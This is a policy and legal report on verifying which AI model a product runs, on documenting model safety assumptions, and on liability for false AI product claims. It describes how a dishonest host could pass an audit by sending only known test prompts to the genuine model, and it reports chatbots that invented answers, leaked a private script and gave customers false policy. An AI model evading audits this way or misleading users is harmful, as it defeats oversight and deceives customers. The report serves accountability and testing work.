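An accurate claim about Larkfield 2 doesn't help a customer whose answers come from something else. The simplest protection is to choose a dated version, which stops the developer from moving the app to a newer model under the same general name. But a dated version doesn't keep everything around the model the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's own account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 although customers' access to it hadn't changed. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

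Abraham and Bucknall add that settings which reduce randomness make one version's answers more repeatable but don't guarantee that the version stays the same. Chatbot users get even less information, since none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version its chatbot used.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, the models revealed their true identity much less often. Even without such a prompt, the models gave only a family name and a developer, and their answers about size or compression were unreliable.

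An auditor can check a service with a statistical test instead of relying on the model's own description. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and compares the two sets of answers word by word. Answers from one model vary, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance would produce. To find out, a program mixes the two sets, splits them at random and measures the difference again, a thousand times. The test flags the service if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

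Cai and colleagues tried this kind of test against 8-bit compression. For smaller models, it caught the compressed version in fewer than 20% of trials, and often in about 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest service. It did better on two Llama models with 70 billion weights each, but the detection rate fell to about 5% when a simulated host sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed version. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The test can therefore expose a careless host, but a determined one could pass it while still using the compressed version.

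Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each piece of text it produced. These depend closely on the weights, so an auditor can use them to detect even a compressed version of the model. The auditor still needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, which rules out models that the developer keeps private. Differences in hardware and software change the numbers slightly. In March 2025, several services, including Anthropic's API and Amazon Bedrock, didn't provide log probabilities.

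Hardware attestation gives the strongest proof. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the host can't tamper with. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one the developer has published. Cai and colleagues point out that the customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

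They measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-weight Llama model running on one Nvidia processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed version produced 943 tokens (pieces of words) per second, less than 3% below the ordinary version's 971. With a single request it was about 15% slower, but a busy host rarely handles one request at a time.

Attestation shows which files ran, but it doesn't show whether they are safe. It would cover Larkfield's filter only if the filter also ran in the sealed part, and it wouldn't cover a check that Nurse Nell's maker added on its own server. It also can't connect the model to a safety test unless Larkfield publishes the hash in its system card. Abraham and Bucknall looked for this link and didn't find it at any developer. Publishing the hash would take almost no effort, but persuading hosts to offer attestation is harder.

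### Shipping a model with its assumptions

Other industries have long sold parts without knowing where customers will use them. A company that sells a pressure sensor for factories can't test it in every factory. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, the sensor comes with a safety manual that describes what the sensor does, how often and in which ways it fails, and what the buyer must do for those figures to hold, such as testing it once a year.

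The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, calls a part developed without a specific car in mind a "safety element out of context". The maker of such a chip writes down what it has assumed about the car, for example that another component will cut the power within a certain time if the chip freezes. The carmaker must check that each assumption is true of its own design. If one isn't, the carmaker has to change the car or justify using the chip in some other way. On railways, EN 50129 requires a system's safety case to list the rules that whoever installs and operates it must follow, called safety application conditions.

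Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's safety argument didn't suit their fictional robotics company, because it relied on the developer's oversight and covered only "severe" harm. They took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, far more than many customers could accept. They recommend that AI developers supply three things: the conditions under which a claim holds and the duties these place on the integrator, the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and test results for one identified configuration.

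A document like this could be short. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer questions about orders and refunds, and Larkfield supplies the following with the model:

- Component: Larkfield 2, release of 12 March 2026, with filter version 4. The hash of the weights is attached.
- Claim: with the shop's refund rules in its system prompt, the model contradicts those rules in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations.
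- Evidence: 6 contradictions in 1,500 test conversations (0.4%).
- Assumptions: adult customers writing in English, no more than 20 messages per conversation, and no ability to pay out money.
- Integrator's duties: keep the filter on, update the rules in the prompt on the day they change, and transfer the customer to a member of staff after 20 messages.
- Known failures: beyond 20 messages, contradictions in 12 of 400 conversations (3%). The model is more likely to give way when a customer says an employee has already promised a refund.
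- Not tested: other languages, speech, and questions about medicines.
- Expiry: the claim lapses if anyone retrains, compresses or replaces the model or the filter.

With six failures in 1,500, the true rate is very probably below 0.9%, so the evidence supports the claim. The chain's marketing staff could repeat the claim with its conditions, but they couldn't write "always gives you the right refund". If the chain wanted the chatbot to serve Polish-speaking customers or issue refunds itself, an engineer could see from the document that Larkfield's result no longer applied and the chain would need to run its own tests.

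The comparison with sensors has limits. Engineers can measure and reproduce the wear, heat and vibration that mostly determine a sensor's failure rate. But a chatbot's failure rate depends on what people type, and customers who learn that one phrase gets refunds will use it more often. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for a developer to write a document for each. Larkfield might cover the ten most common and state clearly that it has tested nothing else.

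Barrett and colleagues note that a claim without conditions would be more useful to customers. If a model were incapable of some kind of harm, the customer wouldn't need to reproduce the developer's safeguards. But they expect such claims to become untenable for the most capable models, which would make the list of conditions more important.

### Testing by the customer

Any company that deploys an AI product can test it on its own tasks, whatever the developer discloses. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the company first write down what the product must do, with a pass mark for each requirement. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a good average can't hide a bad result in one group. Finally, it holds back any update that fails a group until someone has reviewed it.

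In one test, seven Claude models answered 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but results on tasks that required a strict output format did not. One model wrote JavaScript where the others wrote Python. Some newer models failed format tasks despite being more capable overall.

A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. Chishti and colleagues think a silent change to the model could explain this. Chance could also explain it, because some prompts passed in one run and failed in another on the same model. The trial was small and manual, so it shows that the method can find problems but not how many it would miss.

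It is hard to set a pass mark for a small test. Suppose the care home tries 50 conversations after each update, and Nurse Nell normally names a dose in 2% of them. If the home accepts no failures, it will reject an unchanged app about 64% of the time. If it allows up to three, it will accept an app whose failure rate has tripled to 6% about 65% of the time. Only a larger test can reliably distinguish the unchanged app from the worse one. Most care homes couldn't run one alone, but a group of them could share the prompts and the work.

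The home also needs to know when to test again. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduced what the service could do, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the model more willing to name doses might count as an improvement and so require no notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers. They would require a full new evaluation after a large shift in what the model can do or how often it refuses, updated documents after a measurable drift in its answers, and a logged notice after any change to a system prompt, filter or connected tool.

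The contract terms that discourage benchmarking can also hinder this testing, and Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, a host, forbids benchmarking as well. OpenAI's November policy now expressly allows evaluation and benchmarking but bans "unsolicited safety testing", without explaining how they differ. A care home that typed in a visitor's question about a fatal dose, to see whether the app would refuse, could be doing either. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, provided that testers publish their methods and notify the developer.

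### Checks at the point of sale

Shops and app stores see listings that the model developer misses, and some already check names for their own reasons. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *About use the terms “ChatGPT” and “OpenAI”*, an iPhone developer said Apple's reviewers had asked for proof of the right to use those words, because users might mistake the app for OpenAI's own. Reviewers could also ask the maker of Nurse Nell which nurse was involved.

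A marketplace could go further and reserve certain words, as Britain's law on automated vehicles lets ministers do. Protected titles such as "nurse" would be the easiest to reserve. The marketplace would have to write its own definitions of terms like "child-safe" or "hallucination-free".

Standard names work in the opposite way, by giving sellers words to use. In 2019 AAA, Consumer Reports and other American organisations published a common list of names for driver-assistance features. The list was voluntary, and Tesla went on selling "Full Self-Driving". A marketplace has more power because it can require the standard name on every listing. Shoppers would then see "medicine reminder, general information only" next to "Nurse Nell", and could filter searches by the plain description.

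Independent testing would catch problems that rules about wording cannot. A laboratory could put every talking toy through the same set of conversations, and Amazon could require AI toys to pass before approving them. The tester would need to buy the toy from an ordinary shop, because a manufacturer could send a sample with stricter filters than the toys it sells.

### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

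Testing costs money each time a product changes. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a toy fails in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations takes about 300 conversations without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours, or 300 hours a year for a toy whose model changes every two months. A large toy company could afford this, but a small one might leave the market or skip the test. Using software to talk to the toy would reduce the cost, and a marketplace could require the full test only for toys that sell in large numbers. A company that can't afford to retest could also reasonably update its product less often.

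Companies may object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This is a weak argument against publishing hashes, test conditions and version dates, since a hash reveals nothing useful about the file behind it. It is a stronger argument against publishing system prompts, which can contain much of an integrator's work. The case for secrecy is strongest for lists of known failures, because a list of phrasings that get past the filter would help a visitor who wanted to know a fatal dose.

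Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer could request the company's latest independent security audit once a year and had to keep it confidential. Larkfield could share its list of failures with integrators on the same terms. The care home wouldn't see the list, so the integrator would have to turn each failure into an instruction that staff could follow, such as calling the pharmacist whenever a resident asks about doubling a dose.

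False reassurance is harder to prevent, because even a check that works can cause it. If the host's hardware proves that Nurse Nell runs on the tested release of Larkfield 2, the app's maker could truthfully print "Verified Larkfield 2" on the listing. A carer would probably read this as approval of the app's medical advice, which nobody has tested. A marketplace's seal could mislead in the same way if it covered only the age label. One remedy is to state the limit in the badge itself, as Tesla did by adding "(Supervised)" to a product's name. A buyer who noticed "Larkfield 2, tested for refund questions only" on a medicine app might ask why it was there.

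## Who is legally answerable for a false claim about an AI product?

The app's maker, the pharmacy chain, or Larkfield's sales staff might have written the claim "Never names a dose" on the listing for Nurse Nell. American and European consumer law both apply first to whoever made the statement. Each company is responsible for what it tells its own customers, even if it copied the words from a supplier, so several companies can break the law with the same false sentence. It is harder to hold a company liable if it contributed to the claim without making it. Separate rules govern compensation for people the product injures.

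### What counts as deception in the United States

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product.

If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, so Nurse Nell's maker would have to think about how elderly residents read its claims, and LexisNexis about how lawyers do. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC doesn't protect people from every misunderstanding, such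 as a buyer's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and it generally ignores boasts that nobody takes seriously.

Accurate small print may not make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline. California's regulator took a similar view of Tesla's disclaimer.

Under the FTC's 1984 policy on substantiation, an advertiser can also break the law by publishing a factual claim without first having a reasonable basis for it. The evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. An advertiser that cites tests must have those tests. An advertiser that publishes a claim before testing it has broken the rule even if the claim is true, although the FTC often doesn't act in that case.

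Workado, which sold the AI-text detector, could cite the Norwegian students' result for academic text, but the FTC charged that the company had never tested the tool under its customers' conditions. The agency didn't accuse the students, who had published the model's weak results along with its strong ones. Workado settled without a monetary judgment, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

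An integrator can still use a developer's figures after this case. If the pharmacy chain used Larkfield's refund chatbot exactly as Larkfield had tested it, Larkfield's report might well be a reasonable basis for repeating the result. The integrator has to check that the conditions match, and it is answerable to its customers if they don't.

Shops and advertising agencies have a somewhat lighter duty. According to the FTC's advertising guide, they may be liable if they help prepare a deceptive advertisement or know about the deception. An agency can't simply accept its client's word that the evidence exists. A catalogue company should ask the manufacturer for proof and treat a refusal as a warning. The guide is old, but its advice also fits a pharmacy chain that writes its own shelf label for Nurse Nell.

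### Supplying someone else's false claim

Under American law, a company can also be liable for giving others the means to mislead the public. Lawyers call this theory "means and instrumentalities", and the FTC used it in an AI case in 2026.

From 2023, CMG, a Georgia company that trades as Cox Media Group, sold small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. CMG claimed that AI picked up conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers and identified people who were about to buy something. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data, and CMG was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Most of the addresses belonged to people nowhere near the businesses that bought the lists.

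CMG hadn't created the service. MindSift, a small New Hampshire firm, sold it on a white-label basis, so CMG could offer it under its own brand. CMG was still liable for the claims on its own website and in its sales pitches. The complaint doesn't expressly allege that CMG knew the claims were false.

The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* charged the supplier on two counts, one for its own false claims and one for the help it gave CMG. That help included marketing copy, a suggested sales question ("Where do you want us to listen?") and ghost-written replies to sceptical customers. The FTC brought the same two counts against a third firm, 1010 Digital Works. It also listed the name "Active Listening" among the ways the companies had made their claims, so federal law, like California's, can treat a product name as a false statement.

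CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, according to the FTC's announcement. The orders became final in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). These sums are poor evidence of how the law divides blame between a reseller and its suppliers, because the companies settled. Without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then sue in federal court to get any money, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

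The FTC had narrowed the theory a few months earlier. Rytr sells an AI writing tool, and one of its functions drafted customer reviews. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers with fake reviews, and Rytr accepted a ban on offering any review-writing service. In December 2025, after the White House told the FTC to revisit orders that burdened AI innovation, the agency cancelled the ban. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, it listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

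- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on customers.
- It supplies a product that is deceptive by nature.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC found that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr hadn't written any deceptive advertising, and an honest customer could use the tool to draft a real review. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint didn't allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had objected in 2024 that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers.

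The complaint did lack proof that the tool had led to any deception, though the pencil comparison is a little simplistic, since a pencil doesn't write reviews by itself. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that companies whose products have legitimate uses can expect the FTC to leave them alone, but that the agency will still pursue false claims about those products.

If Larkfield sent the app's maker a leaflet with "never names a dose" on it, it would be in MindSift's position. If it supplied only the model and an accurate system card, the maker alone would probably be answerable for the listing. The question is harder if Larkfield has seen the listing, knows about the ten failures, and keeps selling access. "Reason to know" might cover that, but neither the Rytr order nor the CMG case settles how much a supplier must have seen.

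The rule may also discourage developers from asking customers about their products, because the answers give regulators more evidence of what the developer knew. In PIRG's sign-up test, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. Making developers responsible for reasonable checks would remove the advantage of not asking, but it would also bring back some of the burden that the FTC wanted to lift from companies like Rytr.

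The narrowing may not last. Two commissioners adopted it, and by Skadden's count the FTC has reopened a final order on its own initiative only one or two other times in two decades. A later Commission could read the old court cases more broadly. The CMG case would survive even on the narrow reading, because supplying a seller with false advertising copy is the clearest of the three situations.

### When the reseller is the victim

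Air AI, an Arizona company, marketed a "conversational AI" that could supposedly hold phone calls of up to 40 minutes and replace human sales staff. It also sold licences to use the technology and resell it to other businesses, which cost between $25,000 and $100,000 according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025). Air AI told prospective buyers that a single large client could bring them a million dollars a month.

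The FTC alleged that the software often couldn't place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. One licence holder spent months building a test agent for a construction company. The agent read aloud parts of its script that were meant to be private, hung up on people who had just answered, and made up answers to questions he hadn't prepared it for. He decided not to show it to the client. Many other licence holders couldn't resell the technology to anyone, according to the complaint.

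His decision probably also kept him out of legal trouble. If he had repeated Air AI's promises as a seller, he would have been making false claims himself, despite his losses as a buyer. A small reseller can therefore be the victim of a false claim and then become liable for repeating it.

The settlement, reached in 2026, includes a judgment of $18 million, but the company and its owners have to pay only $50,000 because the FTC accepted that they couldn't afford the rest. It also permanently bans them from selling business opportunities. Customers had lost about $19 million. If the $50,000 goes to them in proportion to their losses, someone who paid $100,000 for a licence will get back roughly $260. The refund guarantee in the contracts didn't protect customers either. In August 2024 one of the owners emailed customers that the company was out of cash, and the FTC says the company kept selling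 licences after that.

### Deploying a product that promised nothing

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. Staff received a phone alert when a customer on camera seemed to match a photograph on a watchlist, and they often then followed the person, told them to leave or called the police. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for the same photograph in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle.

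Rite Aid couldn't blame a false claim by its supplier. The FTC's account of its 2023 case quotes the first supplier expressly refusing to vouch for the system's accuracy and disclaiming responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid deployed the system anyway, without asking whether anyone had tested it. It knew about the false matches by the time it went to a second supplier, but again didn't ask for test results.

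The FTC treated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition as an unfair practice rather than a deceptive one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Shoppers could hardly avoid the harm because Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal the system. The proposed settlement banned the chain from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them.

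A supplier's disclaimer is therefore a reason for a deployer to run its own tests. A care home that buys Nurse Nell under a contract that promises nothing about accuracy has been warned that the product may be inaccurate. Rite Aid is not settled law, though, because the company reached a settlement before any court ruled on the theory. Skadden also finds that the FTC has since largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products do, as opposed to what companies say about them.

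### State officials and other American enforcers

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws, so they can act when the FTC doesn't. Texas used one of these laws to reach its settlement with Pieces Technologies over claims about its hallucination rate. In August 2025, the Texas office also opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that people might take for qualified mental-health professionals. The investigation shows the office applying ordinary advertising law to a chatbot's persona, though it isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

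In an April 2024 advisory, the Massachusetts Attorney General warned developers, suppliers and users of AI that the state's consumer law already covers companies that misstate an AI system's reliability or safety, or supply one that doesn't work for its advertised purpose. In 2025 the office reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that included failing to test its AI lending models for unfair effects. Like Rite Aid, Earnest was the company using the system on its customers.

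California has gone further on names. Since January 2026, a law known as AB 489 has let the state's licensing boards act against a company that develops or deploys an AI system if its advertising or behaviour implies that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The name "Nurse Nell" would be an obvious candidate for such action. Both the company that built the app and the one that put it into use can be liable for the name, which helps with a problem the Tesla case left open.

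A separate agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces the law against false claims to investors. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had presented another company's AI as its own and had overstated how far the system could work without human help.

The advertising industry also polices some claims through the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) describes the Division's objections to companies advertising AI features before release and to demonstrations that the product can't match. The Division's decisions have no legal force, but regulators and opposing lawyers read them.

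State powers may shrink under a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026 on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving users if it secretly steers a model's answers towards a goal they wouldn't expect. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that this includes changes made to comply with state AI laws. The FTC suggested that federal law could override a state law that required such changes. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

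Part of the proposal would matter even if the argument about state laws failed. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC accepts that a wrong answer from an AI system isn't deception by itself, but a company may be liable if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. The company can correct users' expectations with a prominent disclosure that isn't buried in the terms of service. Larkfield could make such a disclosure to the app's maker but would have no way to show it to residents.

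### European duties along the chain

The European Union regulates AI products and their advertising under separate laws. The AI Act sets out which company must test and document a system, while a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices governs what traders tell consumers.

The Act's heaviest duties fall on the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, another company takes over those duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on sale, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the care home bought a general chatbot built on Larkfield 2 and used it to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the home would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the seller had never offered the chatbot for use in recruitment.

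The original provider is then no longer the provider of the changed system. It still has to share information and give reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy could be enough to specify this.

Advertising can also move a product into the high-risk group, because promotional statements help define a system's intended purpose. An app sold as a pill reminder probably isn't high-risk. But if its listing promises to tell patients which medicine to take, the app may count as a medical device, and medical software that needs approval from an outside body can be high-risk.

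Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that state its accuracy, how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could make the system unsafe, and the risks of foreseeable misuse. These instructions come close to the full five-part claim, but they go to the care home, not the resident.

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give integrators documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the acceptable uses, release date, licence, model size and information about the training data, but not safety test results. Developers of the most powerful models must document their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, but integrators have no express right to see them. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from Article 53's documentation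 duties.

Fine-tuning rarely makes an integrator responsible for the model itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 100 examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals, but it uses far less computing power than that.

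Several of these duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, July 2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model developers' documentation for integrators (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, including Articles 13 and 25 | 2 December 2027 |
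| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Until the end of 2027, a European buyer who has seen a false claim depends mostly on the older directive on commercial practices. Under that directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every fact is correct. The deception can concern a product's risks, its fitness for a purpose or the results of tests on it. "Powered by Larkfield 2", which is true but suggests the wrong thing, could fall under this rule.

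The directive applies to any trader, including both the pharmacy chain and the app's maker, and good faith is no defence. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), an Austrian travel agency told customers that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had guaranteed this by contract but then broke the contract. The EU's Court of Justice held that the claim could be misleading even if the agency had been as careful as a professional should be. A pharmacy that repeats a false accuracy figure from the app's maker would be in the same position, though it might recover its losses from the maker.

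European courts and authorities can also require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader can't. The American rule is stricter about timing because the trader must have the evidence before publishing the claim. But the EU now gives consumers personal remedies, such as compensation or a price reduction, while only the FTC can enforce Section 5. Americans who want their money back have to use other laws, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Tesla's buyers makes it harder for them to do so as a group.

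The directive protects only consumers. A resident's daughter who buys Nurse Nell for her mother can rely on the directive, but the care home, as a business, would have to rely on its contract or on national rules about misleading advertising to businesses. The FTC acts against false claims made to either group. DLA Piper counts 13 FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims since 2024, and seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses.

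### When the chatbot makes the false claim

A company's chatbot can mislead customers, just as claims written by people can. The best-known ruling on a misleading chatbot came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same site stating that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused it.

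In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, employees or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

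The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected known errors might therefore have a defence. The company that supplied the chatbot wasn't part of the case. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it rests on the ordinary legal principle that a business is responsible for its own customer service.

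Judges have been more lenient towards companies that offer a general chatbot with warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it had warned users about errors and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a chatbot that had given wrong information about a college and then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The court held that the chatbot couldn't make a promise on the company's behalf, and that the company had taken reasonable care, in part through its warnings.

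The Hamburg Regional Court in Germany was stricter in 2025, when it temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own. But defamation law protects the person a statement is about, and that person never agreed to any warnings.

The cases differ mainly in what the user could reasonably expect. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, while the Georgia journalist and the Hangzhou user asked a general chatbot about a third party. Nurse Nell is closer to the airline's case. A resident who asks the tablet in her room whether the nurse has already given her the evening pills is asking the home about its own service. A warning on the login screen that only staff have seen wouldn't help the home's defence much.

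### Sellers nobody can find

All these rules depend on being able to identify the company that made the claim. Most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found had no identifiable owner, and the plush bunny that Amazon removed soon reappeared under another seller's name. A regulator can't serve an order on an unidentified seller, and a judgment against a shell company is worth even less than the one against Air AI.

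In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers, according to the FTC. A seller counts as high-volume after at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A seller that sold 150 toys under each of five names could stay below the threshold unless the marketplace connected them. The law covers physical consumer products, so it does little about apps or access to models.

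A marketplace that knows about a misleading claim may share responsibility for it, according to FindLaw, which advises marketplaces to ask for the data behind a manufacturer's claims before listing a product. But an American marketplace has a strong defence when an outside seller wrote the listing, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. The defence is weaker if the marketplace writes the claim itself, for instance in a badge or an AI-written summary of the product.

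The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. Marketplaces, except small ones, must collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before letting it sell to European consumers, whatever its sales volume, and must make reasonable efforts to check this information. A marketplace isn't liable for an illegal listing it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does. It can lose this protection under consumer law if shoppers would reasonably think it was the seller. After learning that a product was illegal, it must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months about the problem, who the trader was and how to seek redress.

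None of this applies to a seller that uses its own website instead of a marketplace. Shadow APIs are often sold this way, and their customers may be app-makers rather than consumers. If Nurse Nell's answers came from such a service, the app's maker would have nobody to sue but would still be liable to its own customers for the words "Powered by Larkfield 2".

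## Who should answer for misuse that a false claim invites?

A regulator can act against a false claim before anyone gets hurt. Responsibility is harder to assign after an injury, because the person who believed the claim has often been careless too. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a death between a driver who wasn't watching the road and Tesla, which had sold him Autopilot.

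### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

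McGee never denied his part. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, and that he had known it was his job to react to a stop sign. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver isn't paying attention. To turn it back on, he had often pulled over and shifted into park and back into drive.

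He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes and expected it to stop for a parked car. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and never braked.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out their negligent misrepresentation claim, the one closest to an accusation of false advertising. Under Florida law, that claim requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Tesla had told the two bystanders nothing. Bloom let the jury hear the claims that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and failed to warn of its dangers.

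Tesla's marketing still mattered to the claim about warnings. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every driver knows not to look away from the road. Bloom answered that the question was whether people would know not to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. She pointed to the name, to Elon Musk's claims that the cars were safer than human drivers, and to Tesla's surveys, in which many consumers took "Autopilot" to mean the car could drive itself. Because the test is what a reasonable person would think, the lack of evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements didn't matter.

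McGee hadn't read the owner's manual either, which would normally defeat a complaint about its warnings. But drivers had to find it on the car's touchscreen, and a plaintiffs' expert said it was hard to get to, so a jury could blame Tesla for his not reading it. The display showed messages to keep his hands on the wheel, but they didn't mention injury or death. Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings.

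A driver who believes the claim can sue over it but has to explain his own carelessness. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck parked at an earlier accident in California. His family alleged that he had relied on Tesla's statements, and for that reason the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let their misrepresentation claims proceed in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). Tesla replied that he had ignored the manual and the warnings in the car, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The bystanders in Florida couldn't sue over Tesla's statements, though they had no carelessness of their own to explain.

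### The verdict and what came after

The jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. It put 67% of the blame on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, and 33% on Tesla. Compensation came to about $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its own share, roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

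Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if a driver had sued over his own injuries and the jury had split the blame the same way, he would have recovered nothing in most states. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so the verdict is a less useful precedent for those cases than the size of the award suggests.

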